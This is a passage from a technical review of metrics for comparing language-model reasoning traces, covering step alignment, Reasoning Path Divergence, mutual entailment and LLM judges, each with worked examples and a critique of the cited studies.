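S ignores where the matched steps stand. Sun and colleagues measure order with a second score, τ (tau), adapted from Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares two rankings by counting how many pairs of items come in the same order in both. The usual version needs a definite match for every step. Theirs lets each step spread a total weight of 1 over the steps of the other trace, in proportion to the cube of the similarity. Cubing concentrates the weight on the strongest match, so similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 become weights of about 0.99 and 0.01. For every pair of steps in one trace, the method then adds up the weight on matches in the same order, in the opposite order, and on a single shared step:

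τ = (same − opposite) / (same + opposite + shared)

The final score averages the two directions and runs from −1 for a full reversal to 1 for identical order.

In the example above, the two well-matched steps come in the same order in both traces, yet τ is only about 0.50 (0.19 in one direction and 0.80 in the other) because of the unmatched third step. That step's weights must still add up to 1, and about 70% of the weight goes to the second trace's first step, although the two steps have a similarity of only 0.4. The formula counts this poor match as a step out of place. An order score can therefore be low because content is missing, and Sun and colleagues advise reading τ together with S.

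Another option is to build order into the matching. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) compares models' solutions to competition problems with expert solutions using Smith–Waterman alignment, a method biologists use to find matching stretches in two genetic sequences. Matches must appear in the same order in both texts. If one trace reversed all five steps of another, the alignment could keep only one of the five true matches. Its score alone could not distinguish a reordered argument from a mostly different one, but separate scores for matching and order can.

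### Known changes to one trace

The previous section gave whole-trace cosines for altered Chinese versions of a trace about whether Aristotle could have used a laptop. Step-level scores from the same test, which included two more versions, are much more spread out.

| Chinese version | S | τ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| direct translation | 0.827 | 0.960 |
| all steps in reverse order | 0.857 | −0.964 |
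| one intermediate step left out | 0.746 | 0.884 |
| some steps merged | 0.723 | 0.891 |
| same content split unevenly | 0.631 | 0.839 |
| several steps collapsed into one broad step | 0.433 | 0.000 |
| concrete dates replaced by general historical claims | 0.366 | 0.643 |
| unrelated trace about corporate governance | 0.035 | 0.495 |

Reversing the argument hardly changed the whole-trace cosine, but it changes τ to almost exactly the opposite value. Replacing the dates with vaguer claims more than halves S. The unrelated trace still has an order score of 0.495, which illustrates the problem with weights that always add up to 1.

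S also depends strongly on granularity. Merging steps lowered it slightly more than removing one did, and splitting the same content unevenly lowered it much more. This happens because of how F1 is computed between single steps. Suppose one trace has two steps of one sentence each, the other puts the same two sentences into a single step, and the two sentences have a similarity of 0.2 to each other. The merged step covers each short step completely, but each short step covers only (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 of the merged one. The F1 and S are therefore both 0.75, even though the two traces contain the same sentences.

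None of the eight versions turns a claim into its opposite. S still uses sentence embeddings, and the tests of negation and altered facts in the previous section suggest that changing "twice" to "once" could leave a sentence closely matched to its original. Averaging reduces the effect further, so in a pair of five-step traces, a drop of 0.1 in one step's best match lowers each coverage by only 0.02.

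### Six models in seven languages

Sun and colleagues applied these metrics to answers from six models: two versions of Claude, two of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from MMLU-ProX (multiple-choice academic questions), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need everyday knowledge) and SciBench (calculations in science). Each model answered 500 questions per benchmark in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, giving 21 language pairs. The two traces in each pair came from translations of the same question, and all models ran at temperature 0.

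The study compared two traces only if both had reached the verified correct answer. A language model also checked the traces, and a question dropped out if any of its correct answers had an invalid trace. Between 268 and 451 of the 500 questions remained in each of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The average scores across these combinations were:

| Metric | Lowest average | Highest average |
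| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-trace similarity | 0.770 | 0.857 |
| Structural similarity S | 0.502 | 0.629 |
| Order consistency τ | 0.307 | 0.470 |

The two metrics use different encoders, and the method rescales only one of them, so the first two rows don't show that whole-trace similarity overstates agreement by 0.2 or 0.3. Sun and colleagues make the same point and compare ranks instead. Within each language pair, between 52.1% and 67.3% of the trace pairs in the top quarter by whole-trace similarity were not in the top quarter by S.

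That share would be 0% if the two metrics ranked trace pairs identically and about 75% if they were unrelated. The actual share is closer to 75%. The metrics are still somewhat related, with average rank correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. About 12% of the top quarter by whole-trace similarity fell into the bottom quarter by S, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Even so, a researcher picking the most consistent explanations by whole-trace similarity would choose a largely different set from one using S.

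The ranks show that the metrics disagree, but not which one is right. One pair of traces is evidence for S. Claude Opus 4.6 says no in both English and Spanish when asked whether it is safe to wear sandals in snow. The English trace describes sandals, then snow, then the risk of frostbite, and considers whether thick socks would help. The Spanish trace starts with safety, lists the risks and compares sandals with winter boots. Whole-trace similarity is 0.875, while S is 0.338 and τ is 0.009. Most readers would probably find the explanations related but noticeably different, which fits the low S better than the high whole-trace similarity.

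The score for a pair from SciBench is harder to defend. The question asks for the original pressure of a gas, given its final pressure and how far it was compressed. The Hindi and Russian traces both find the initial volume, apply Boyle's law, convert the result from bar to atmospheres and round to 3.38. The Russian trace lists the data first and combines the law and the calculation in one step, while the Hindi trace uses two. These are the same explanation under nearly every sense of sameness in the first section apart from wording and granularity. But S is 0.269, lower than for the sandals, and only the τ of 0.832 gives any indication of how alike they are.

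To test whether differences in granularity explain all of the disagreement between the metrics, Sun and colleagues repeated the rank comparison using only traces with equal numbers of steps. The share outside the top quarter by S barely changed on average and ranged from 49.5% to 71.0%. This rules out a simple effect of one trace having more steps than the other, but not an effect of dividing the same content at different places, since the two Boyle's law traces both go through five moves.

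The step table can also show where two traces differ, which a single cosine can't. Across the 18 combinations, the final step of the English trace had the weakest matches, 0.042 below the middle steps on average, even though both traces reached the same answer. Short final steps account for part of this gap in two of the three benchmarks.

### The test against human readers

The bilingual volunteers from the first section graded 60 pairs in each study without seeing any scores. These are the rank correlations between each metric and their average grades:

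| Metric | English–Chinese | English–Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural similarity S | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Order consistency τ | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Whole-trace similarity | −0.07 | 0.03 |

The comparison is fair because of how Sun and colleagues chose the pairs. They divided each metric's range into thirds and drew pairs from all nine combinations. Both metrics varied about as much in the sample as in the full set. If they had picked only pairs with high whole-trace similarity, that metric would have hardly varied, which would have guaranteed it a poor correlation. The correlations of S and of whole-trace similarity differed by a statistically significant amount in both studies (p = 0.007 each time), which is stronger evidence than finding one correlation significant and the other not.

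On a scale where 0 is "substantially different", 1 is "partially different" and 2 is "same", the English–Spanish pairs had an average grade of 0.92 in the lowest third by S and 1.65 in the highest. When the pairs were divided by whole-trace similarity instead, the average stayed near 1.3 in every third. The English–Chinese grades rose less with S, from 1.07 to 1.42, so even the pairs in the highest third were on average slightly closer to "partially different" than to "same". S can help sort pairs by similarity, but it can't replace a reader's judgment of a single pair.

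The volunteers' reasons also support the metric. In the English–Spanish study, they ticked missing content, granularity and order three to four times as often for pairs in the lowest third of S scores as for pairs in the highest third, while the wording tag changed little. If S mainly tracked phrasing, the wording tag would have changed a lot and the other three little.

But the rubric and the metric overlap to some extent. S and τ change when steps are merged, missing or reordered, and readers using the rubric had to mark down those same differences. Lee and colleagues asked only about approach, so their annotators would have had little reason to care about a merged step, and S might correlate less well with their labels.

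The study is also small. All the labelled traces came from Claude Opus 4.6, both language pairs included English, and the correlations are moderate. Sun and colleagues say the human results support their automated findings, but they don't claim that S beats other possible metrics.

### Two English traces, and two other encoders

Every comparison so far is between traces in different languages, so low scores could come from the change of language or from ordinary variation between traces. To separate these two causes, Sun and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 reword English questions as much as possible without changing their meaning. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 then answered the reworded questions in English.

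For 272 of the 337 questions left after filtering, the two English traces had a higher S than the average of that question's English–foreign pairs. The average difference across all 337 was 0.090 (95% interval 0.077 to 0.103), and it varied about threefold between combinations of model and benchmark. Rescaling may have favoured the English pairs slightly, by at most 0.024 in any combination.

Language therefore matters, but it accounts for only a minor part of the distance from a perfect score. Average S was 0.51 to 0.58 across languages and still only 0.59 to 0.70 between two English traces. A perfect score isn't a realistic target, since even the direct translation in the Aristotle example reached only 0.827, but traces in the same language clearly still vary a lot. The two metrics also still disagreed, with 41.2% to 60.0% of the top quarter by whole-trace similarity falling outside the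 top quarter by S. These percentages are rough because each combination had only 41 to 68 questions, which left 10 to 17 in the top quarter.

This control is the closest the study comes to asking one model the same question twice. Sun and colleagues did not resample an identical prompt with random sampling turned on. It is hard to predict whether such samples would score above or below 0.59 to 0.70, because using an identical question should make the traces more similar, while random sampling should make them less similar.

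The encoder could also be responsible for some of these numbers. Sun and colleagues recomputed S for Claude Opus 4.6 with BGE-M3, which they had used for whole traces, and with a small version of MiniLM, estimating new floors and ceilings each time. Subtracting the gaps they report from the unchanged whole-trace scores gives these averages for S:

| Encoder for the steps | StrategyQA | MMLU-ProX | SciBench | Top quarter by whole-trace similarity that is outside the top quarter by S |
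| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaBSE | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 60.0% |
| BGE-M3 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 54.4% |
| MiniLM | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 59.6% |

The last column is fairly stable, and it stays above half when both metrics use BGE-M3, so the disagreement doesn't come from using two encoders. The scores themselves are less stable. Switching from LaBSE to MiniLM raised S on StrategyQA by 0.11 with no change in the traces, which is more than the average difference between staying in English and changing language. A statement such as "this model's explanations are 60% consistent" would therefore depend on the encoder as much as on the model. The ranking of individual questions was more stable, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.91 between the new encoders' scores and the LaBSE scores.

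### Summarising the steps first

Splitting a trace at its headers works when the model has been told to write them. Long reasoning traces often have false starts, repeated checks and no clear divisions. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) handle this in *Reasoning Path Divergence* by having a language model rewrite each solution as a short list of steps before matching.

They built their metric to choose training data. A model trained on only one solution per problem may learn to repeat one way of reasoning, which makes extra attempts at a hard problem less useful, so they wanted several solutions per problem that use different reasoning. They chose from OpenThought3, a collection of 53,125 mathematics problems with 16 long solutions each, which is far too many to compare by hand.

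Reasoning Path Divergence, or RPD, has three stages:

1. A language model, Qwen3-14B, summarises each solution in three to five steps. Its instructions are to leave out particular numbers but to be specific about the method, so that "Calculate 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2" becomes "Combine the individual rates to find the total work rate."
2. An encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turns each step summary into a vector.
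3. For each step of the shorter list, the algorithm finds the smallest cosine distance to any step of the longer list. RPD is the average of these distances.

RPD is a distance, so a higher value means a greater difference. If the numbers in the earlier table were plain cosines between step summaries, the best matches of 0.9 and 0.8 for the shorter, two-step trace would correspond to distances of 0.1 and 0.2. RPD would be their average, 0.15, which is 1 minus the second trace's coverage of 0.85. The longer trace's unmatched third step, which lowered S to 0.77, would not affect RPD.

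Ju and colleagues chose this treatment of unequal lengths so that a more detailed restatement of a solution would count as nearly the same. It works well for that purpose and avoids much of S's penalty for granularity. They also argue that it ensures a solution with a genuinely new step counts as distant, and *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) repeats this argument when it uses RPD to measure diversity. Under the formula, that is true only when the new step is in the shorter list. If a longer solution contained everything in the shorter one and then added a second, quite different proof, RPD would be close to zero.

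When two solutions have the same number of steps, the distance between them can also depend on which comes first, because the algorithm treats the first as the shorter one. Such ties must be common when every list has three to five steps. Suppose two solutions have two steps each. The first solution's first step has similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to the two steps of the second solution, and its second step has similarities of 0.8 and 0.3. Starting from the first solution gives a distance of 0.15, because both of its steps are most similar to the same step of the other. Starting from the second gives 0.40. A measure of whether two traces agree should not depend on their order in a file, and averaging the two directions would fix this.

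In one example in the paper, the problem is to find the constant term in a sum of two polynomial products. One solution multiplies everything out and reads off the constant. The other multiplies only the constant terms and adds the results. The embeddings of the full texts were 0.015 apart, a larger distance than that of only about 44% of the pairs that Ju and colleagues sampled. The solutions' RPD was 0.259, larger than that of about 87% of the pairs. The percentiles make a better comparison than the raw distances, because nearly all whole-text distances fell between 0 and 0.04.

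In a broader test, several methods each picked the pair of solutions they rated most different for each of 100 problems, and a language model judged whether the two used different strategies. It judged them different for 27% of the problems when pairs were chosen at random, 40% with distances between full texts, 48% with distances between embeddings of the complete summaries, and 53% with RPD. Summarising added 8 points over full texts, and matching step by step added another 5, which could easily be chance with 100 problems. The test also required only finding the most different pair among many, which is easier than deciding whether one given pair is the same.

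Summaries also have drawbacks. Two traces that use the same method with different numbers should look alike once summarised, even if one contains an arithmetic error. The score also depends on which steps the summarising model identifies as the core ones. Ju and colleagues replaced their summariser with a smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that models trained on the selected solutions did about equally well on mathematics benchmarks. This shows that the selection remained useful for training, but not that the two summarisers gave individual pairs the same distances.

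Ju and colleagues also used RPD on resampled outputs, which the multilingual study did not cover. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem in a hard set and averaged RPD over the pairs of correct solutions. On problems that a model solved 2 to 12 times out of 16, the average was 0.158 after training on solutions chosen by RPD and 0.152 after ordinary training with one solution per problem. On problems it solved 13 times or more, the averages were 0.126 and 0.133, respectively. These differences are hard to interpret without a floor and a ceiling for RPD.

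## Can mutual entailment show that two rationales are equivalent?

Step alignment relies on embeddings to match sentences, so it can treat a claim and its denial as nearly the same. Natural language inference, the task in the *LiTEx* study, addresses that difference directly. A program labels a pair of texts *entailment* if the second follows from the first, *contradiction* if the first rules out the second, and *neutral* otherwise. "There are 15 handshakes" entails "There are more than ten handshakes", contradicts "There are 30 handshakes", and is neutral towards "The six people are strangers".

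Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "15" entails "more than ten", but not the reverse. When each text entails the other, neither contains information that the other lacks, so *mutual entailment* is a natural test of whether two texts mean the same thing.

### The test on short answers

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They wanted to measure how unsure a model is about an answer, leaving aside how unsure it is about the wording. To do this, they sampled up to 20 answers to the same prompt, usually ten, and had to decide which of them meant the same. For any two answers, the test works as follows:

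1. Put the question in front of each answer.
2. Join the two texts with a separator and give them to an inference model, which returns one of the three labels. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a fairly small model trained on MNLI, a data set of labelled sentence pairs.
3. Swap the two texts and run the model again.
4. Call the answers equivalent only if both labels are "entailment".

The question has to come before the answer because a short answer often makes no claim by itself. "Paris" alone can't entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it does when it follows the question "What is the capital of France?" *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) applies the same strict rule, also in the context of the question, to group answers such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein".

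### How accurate was it?

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two data sets and compared the test's results with their labels. The test's accuracy was 92.7% on TriviaQA, where a typical answer is a word or short phrase, and 95.5% on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. Their appendix gives 95.3% for CoQA, which is probably the right figure because it corresponds to a whole number of correct results (286 of 300).

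These are good results for 2023, but raw accuracy can overstate how well a test works when most pairs belong in one category, as the first section showed for raw agreement. On CoQA, the test sorted ten answers into an average of 1.27 meanings when the model had answered correctly and 1.77 when it hadn't. If the hand-labelled samples were similar, labelling every pair "same" would also have scored well. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) guards against this by reporting results separately for questions where the human annotator found one meaning and those with several.

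The inference model was also less accurate when answers were poorly formed. At a temperature of 1.5, which makes word choice much more random, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 of the same model's verdicts at this setting and found only 61% correct.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) moved on to full-sentence answers, which averaged about 96 characters. They compared DeBERTa with general-purpose language models prompted to choose among the same three labels. For sentence-length answers they chose GPT-3.5, because its labels agreed well with human raters and helped to detect wrong answers. For short factual claims they preferred DeBERTa, which detected errors best on their training data. The best checker therefore varied with the texts, and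 they chose it partly for how well it helped to detect errors, not only for how well it matched human judgments of sameness.

Later checks on answers to factual questions are mostly encouraging. *SePer* (2025) reports that an entailment model's verdicts match human labels much better than word matching does, and almost as well as GPT-4's verdicts. But *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs of short answers that a small inference model had merged, and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. Replacing exact matching with entailment also lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method in that study by 1.1 to 2.6 points, so recognising paraphrases doesn't automatically improve a measure of agreement, even on answers a few words long.

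### What changes when the texts are rationales

Trace A is about as short as any rationale anyone would want to compare, yet at about 180 characters it is nearly twice as long as the average answer in Farquhar's sentence-length experiments. The traces in Sun and colleagues' study often ran past 1,000 tokens. At three or four characters per token, a 1,000-token trace is 30 to 40 times as long as Farquhar's average answer, and far longer than the sentence pairs used to train DeBERTa on entailment. A prompted language model can process texts of this length, but its agreement with human raters on single sentences is weak evidence that it can compare whole arguments reliably.

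Length would be a problem even for a checker that made no mistakes, because mutual entailment requires every claim in each text to follow from the other, and longer texts contain more claims. Suppose two traces give the same explanation in ten claims each, and each claim has a 95% chance of following from the other trace. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten follow is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 in one direction and about 0.36 in both. Requiring mutual entailment would then reject nearly two thirds of such pairs.

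Farquhar and colleagues ran into this difficulty with biographies of only about 440 characters. They point out that equivalence is harder to apply to passages with many propositions, which may agree only in part. Their solution avoids comparing whole passages:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
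3. The original model answers each question three more times, as briefly as possible.
4. The entailment check compares these short answers with one another and with the original claim.

This procedure detected false claims in 21 biographies better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with how the language model split up the text in every case, but most of the errors came from the questions, which were often badly targeted.

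However, the procedure tests whether the model repeats a claim when asked about it, not whether a second explanation uses that claim. A model that wrote Trace C could easily answer "30" if asked for six times five, but that answer would not make Trace C an explanation by overcounting.

A researcher could instead split both traces into claims and check whether each claim in one follows from the other trace. This would keep the texts short and show where they differ, as step alignment's table of similarities does. It still would not detect differences in order, because reversing a list of claims leaves the same claims to check. It also would not detect differences in which claims support which others, unless the splitting preserved statements such as "we halve 30 because it counts each handshake twice".

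### Different derivations can entail each other

The most basic problem is that Traces A and C entail each other in the strict logical sense. In the puzzle, six people meet and each pair shakes hands once. It follows both that six times five counts every handshake twice and that, if the people arrive one at a time and greet whoever is there, the numbers of greetings are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Given the puzzle, then, neither trace could be right while the other was wrong.

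The same holds for any two correct derivations in mathematics, since every step follows from the problem together with ordinary arithmetic. A perfect checker would therefore return "entailment" in both directions for every pair of correct traces. The test would put all correct traces into one group, as Lean's built-in notion of identity does with proofs of the same proposition, so it would no longer measure whether the traces agree.

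Putting the question first makes the test work for "Paris", but it contributes to this failure because the question supplies the premises from which both derivations follow. Leaving the question out would help little, since most traces restate those premises anyway.

Real inference models don't work out all the consequences of a text. When testing whether Trace A entails Trace C, a model could reasonably output "neutral", because A never mentions people arriving. It could even output "contradiction", because A has each person shaking hands with five others, while in C "the first greets nobody". The two statements are compatible, since the first person to arrive later receives five greetings, but seeing this requires following the set-up. So the test may well separate A from C in practice, but only because the model misses the entailment.

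A more capable checker could therefore do worse at telling explanations apart. A researcher can ask a language model to consider only what the text states, not what follows from it, but then the result depends on what the model counts as stated. The difficulty comes from entailment itself, which concerns whether one text can be true while another is false, whereas an explanation also depends on which facts the writer uses to reach the conclusion.

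The problem is smaller for factual questions. One rationale might advise against sandals in snow because of frostbite and another because of slipping. Neither reason follows from the other, so an accurate checker would label the pair neutral in both directions and count the explanations as different. Mutual entailment seems to work best for short rationales that cite separate facts, and worst for mathematics.

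### One entailment or two?

One added detail can make even a short text fail the strict rule. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives three examples that DeBERTa rejected. In one, both answers describe mammals as warm-blooded with hair, but the second adds "like humans and dogs". In another, both answers say that mitochondria supply energy to cells, but only one adds "in the body".

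Grewal and colleagues propose using the average cosine similarity of the answers instead, which is 0.927 for the mammal pair and 0.974 for the mitochondria pair. In their experiments, this predicted whether an answer was correct at least as well as the entailment method. But a measure can predict correctness without identifying equivalent answers, and Adeola's altered copies showed that a high cosine is weak evidence of equivalence.

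Another option is to keep the entailment test but require it in only one direction. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) argues that two answers can contain the same relevant information even if one of them adds something, and uses whichever direction of entailment is stronger. For their biographies, Farquhar and colleagues treated two texts as having the same meaning if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They introduced this looser rule partly to compensate for DeBERTa, which missed slightly more entailments than the GPT models did.

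The two rules disagree when entailment holds in one direction and the other direction is neutral. For example, Trace A without its remark about counting twice reads: "Each of the six people shakes hands with five others. Six times five is 30, so the number of handshakes is 30 ÷ 2 = 15." The full trace entails this shorter one. The shorter one doesn't state that each handshake is counted twice in the 30, so a checker that goes only by the stated text would label that direction neutral. The two traces are then different under the strict rule but the same under the loose one.

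The table below applies both rules to this pair and some others. The labels are ones a reader might give when judging only what each text states, not the output of an inference model.

| Trace A compared with... | From A to the other | From the other to A | Strict rule | Loose rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace B | entailment | entailment | same | same |
| Trace A without the remark | entailment | neutral | different | same |
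| "There are 15 handshakes." | entailment | neutral | different | same |
| Trace C | neutral | neutral | different | different |
| Trace A with "once" for "twice" | contradiction | contradiction | different | different |

For the trace without the remark, the strict verdict fits Sun and colleagues' rubric better, and the loose verdict fits Lee and colleagues' rubric better. In the last row, both rules detect the change from "twice" to "once", which is an advantage over embeddings.

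The bare answer in the third row is a serious problem for the loose rule. Traces A and C both entail "There are 15 handshakes", so the rule treats the bare answer as the same explanation as each of them, although it treats A and C as different. Like a similarity cut-off, the rule isn't transitive. It also counts a text with no reasoning as equivalent to a full explanation.

The same pattern can occur with facts. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model gives the launch of BSkyB's digital service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others. The strict rule separates the year from the full date, which Farquhar and colleagues consider too sensitive in that context. The loose rule would join them, but it would also join "1998" with "2 November 1998", which contradicts the October date.

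For rationales, the choice between the strict and loose rules depends on what a researcher wants to count. The strict rule will overstate variety when a model sometimes includes an optional remark. The loose rule will treat a trace that explains a result as equivalent to one that only states it. A researcher could instead record entailment in each direction separately and report when one trace contains the other.

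### The Alignment Score

*Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an inference model to compare reasoning steps only with other steps in the same chain. Its *Alignment Score* then measures how similar the resulting patterns are for a model's chain and a reference chain.

For steps i and j of one chain, the inference model gives probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction, written p_E, p_N and p_C. The score uses their entropy, which measures how unsure the inference model is about the label:

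H(i, j) = −(p_E log₂ p_E + p_N log₂ p_N + p_C log₂ p_C)

The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one label and about 1.58 if all three are equally likely. The values for all pairs of steps form a matrix. Wang and colleagues take the entries above its diagonal, which cover each pair once, and divide them by their sum so that they add up to 1. This gives a list r for the reference chain and a list q for the model's chain. With m as the average of the two lists, the score is:

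D = ½ Σ r log₂(r/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Alignment Score = 100 × (1 − D)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and at most 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms.

Suppose that two sampled chains and a reference each have three statements, and therefore three pairs:

| Chain | Entropies of the three pairs | After dividing by their sum |
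| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Sample 1 | 0.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Sample 2 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |

Each sample scores about 94 against the reference, but the samples score only 79 against each other. High scores against a reference therefore don't establish that the samples agree.

The formula also discards much of the inference model's output. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.16 whether the likely label is entailment or contradiction, so a chain in which each step supports the next could have the same matrix as one in which the steps contradict each other. Dividing by the sum also removes the overall level of uncertainty, so entropies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 would score a perfect 100 against Sample 1.

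The chains' subject matter does not affect the comparison either, so two chains could score 100 against each other without sharing any claims. In the paper's opening illustration, the reference chain is about lightning and thunder, while the model's output is about why ice floats.

### Data and results

The experiments used eight models and 1,024 multiple-choice science questions, half from ARC-Challenge and half from ScienceQA. The reference chains had one to four steps before the conclusion, with 256 chains of each length. The prompt contained a worked example for another question and an instruction to answer in the same style with exactly the same number of steps.

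Language models wrote the references that Wang and colleagues describe as human-preferred. According to their appendix, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced more than 15,000 candidates. The researchers discarded those with wrong answers, kept about 2,000 that a language model rated highly for readability and coherence, and then manually checked them. They did not collect human preference labels.

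Average scores ran from 76.0 for Falcon-7B to 84.0 for DeepSeek-R1. Across the eight models, these averages correlated at 0.88, 0.83 and 0.87 with results on MATH, GPQA and MMLU, which test mathematics, science and general knowledge. Stronger models therefore tended to produce chains whose pattern was closer to the references. They may reason better or may be better at imitating the example in the prompt, and correlations across eight models can't separate these explanations. Within each model, scores had standard deviations of about 15 to 17 points, about twice the gap between the lowest and highest average.

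The scores for the shortest chains don't fit the published formula. A chain with one step and a conclusion has only one pair, so its share is always 1 after dividing by the sum. The divergence is then 0 and the score should be 100, but the reported averages for these chains are between 75 and 82. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one pair carries no information about structure, but that doesn't explain the lower scores. The actual calculation must differ somehow from the formula.

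In another experiment, the researchers sampled several chains for the same question and used the score to choose one. Choosing the highest-scoring chain was 0.57 percentage points more accurate than majority voting, averaged over the models. A second method took the majority answer, then chose the highest-scoring chain that supported it. Choosing among those chains can't change the answer, except perhaps when the vote is tied, but this method's accuracy was still 0.38 points above majority voting. Much of the 0.57-point gain may therefore be variation between runs.

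The second method had a clearer effect on readability. A language model rated this method's chains more readable in 45.5% of comparisons and the ordinary majority-vote chains more readable in 22.5%, with ties in the rest. Two other inference models gave similar results. This is some evidence that the score helps select readable explanations, at least as judged by a language model.

None of these experiments tested whether two samples gave the same explanation. The samples came from one prompt, but the researchers scored each against a reference, not against the other samples. The formula could compare two samples directly if they had the same number of steps, which the prompt guaranteed here but ordinary sampling does not. Even then, a high score would mean that the inference model was unsure in similar places in both chains. To test whether that is related to whether the traces agree, a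 researcher would need human labels for pairs like those among Traces A, B and C.

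## How well do language models judge whether two traces reason alike?

Mutual entailment can't separate different correct derivations, because it depends only on whether one text can be true while the other is false. A researcher can instead ask a language model, called an *LLM judge*, whether two traces use the same reasoning. The judge can work with any written definition of sameness, including definitions that no formula captures, such as "the same approach". But human annotators interpreted written definitions differently from one another, and a judge may interpret them in yet another way.

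### Pairs, grades and groups

Judges differ in how much they read at once and in what they return.

| Design | What the judge reads | What it returns | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict on a pair | a problem, two solutions and their summaries | similar or diverse | Ju and colleagues, with Qwen3-14B |
| Grade for a pair | two traces | same, partially different or substantially different | Sun and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 |
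| Verdict on a set | summaries of all the solutions to a problem | one strategy or at least two | Ju and colleagues, with Qwen3-14B |
| Grouping | correct solutions to a problem | groups, each with a name and a core idea | Lee and colleagues, with GPT-5.2 |

The number of pairs to judge grows quickly with the number of samples. Sixteen solutions form 120 pairs, and 64 form 2,016. Lee and colleagues avoid judging every pair by having the judge sort at most eight solutions at a time into groups. One representative of each group then goes into a final round, and the other solutions are placed wherever their representative is. Sixty-four solutions need only nine calls, and sorting up to 64 solutions for each of 150 problems cost about $7.

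The two rounds can make an early mistake worse. If the judge wrongly grouped Traces A, B and C from the handshake puzzle together and C became the representative, A and B would end up in whichever group the judge then put C in.

Reading many solutions at once may also be harder than comparing two. Ju and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to pick the most different pair from summaries of all the solutions to a problem. A separate pair judge found different strategies in 44% of the pairs the model picked and 53% of the pairs chosen by RPD, their step-based distance. With 100 problems, that difference could be due to chance.

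### Where the prompt draws the line

In early trials by Lee and colleagues, a judge given a simple request to group solutions by approach made too many groups, separating solutions that differed only in notation, formatting or a final check. The final prompt therefore lists differences to ignore, including the order of steps and the level of detail, and includes an instruction to "prefer merging rather than splitting" when a distinction is unclear. Under the prompt's test, two solutions usually belong together if one sentence can explain why both methods work.

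For Traces A and B, that sentence might be "count every handshake from both sides, then halve". It doesn't describe Trace C, in which people arrive one at a time. The test is less clear for a trace that quotes the formula n(n − 1)/2 without explaining it.

The paper also prints six actual solutions to a geometry problem as a case the judge grouped correctly. The task is to find the length of CD, the bisector of angle C, in a triangle with sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15. All six first use the same theorem to find that D divides AB into lengths of 5 and 4. Four then use a formula for the length of an angle bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines. By the prompt's definition, these are most naturally three approaches. A stricter reader could count one, since the solutions share their first half and the bisector formula follows from Stewart's theorem. Two of the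 four solutions that use the formula also place the right angle at the wrong corner. They never use that claim, so it doesn't affect the approach, but a judge comparing claims would have to count it as a difference.

The pair judge used by Ju and colleagues has a stricter rule, under which two solutions are different only if they differ in a "completely distinct, independent, high-level strategic choice" that changes the whole solution. Solving a system of equations by substitution and solving it by elimination count as the same method, and so do proving a result and assuming it. But Ju and colleagues also prompt the judge to assume that the solutions share a high-level strategy and to look for diversity within it, so a judge that followed both instructions literally could never call two solutions different.

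Lee and colleagues tell the judge to merge when in doubt, while Sun and colleagues told their annotators to choose the grade that indicates a greater difference. Judges following these different instructions can therefore give opposite verdicts on a borderline pair.

What counts as the same approach can differ between prompts, even within one study. Lee and colleagues used another GPT-5.2 judge to find problems that allow several approaches. Under its prompt's rule for simple problems, all plans for solving a problem count as a single approach if one standard method dominates. The handshake puzzle has a well-known formula, so it could well fall under this rule, and Traces A and C would then count as the same.

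### Tests against human readers

Ju and colleagues had annotators choose 100 pairs of solutions, half with the same reasoning path and half with different ones. The judge's verdicts were:

| | Judge: diverse | Judge: same | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human label: diverse | 41 | 9 | 50 |
| Human label: same | 13 | 37 | 50 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The judge was right on 41 + 37 = 78 pairs. To calculate Cohen's kappa, we need the agreement expected by chance. The human labels are half "diverse" and half "same", while the judge answered "diverse" 54% of the time:

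expected agreement = 0.50 × 0.54 + 0.50 × 0.46 = 0.50

κ = (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.56

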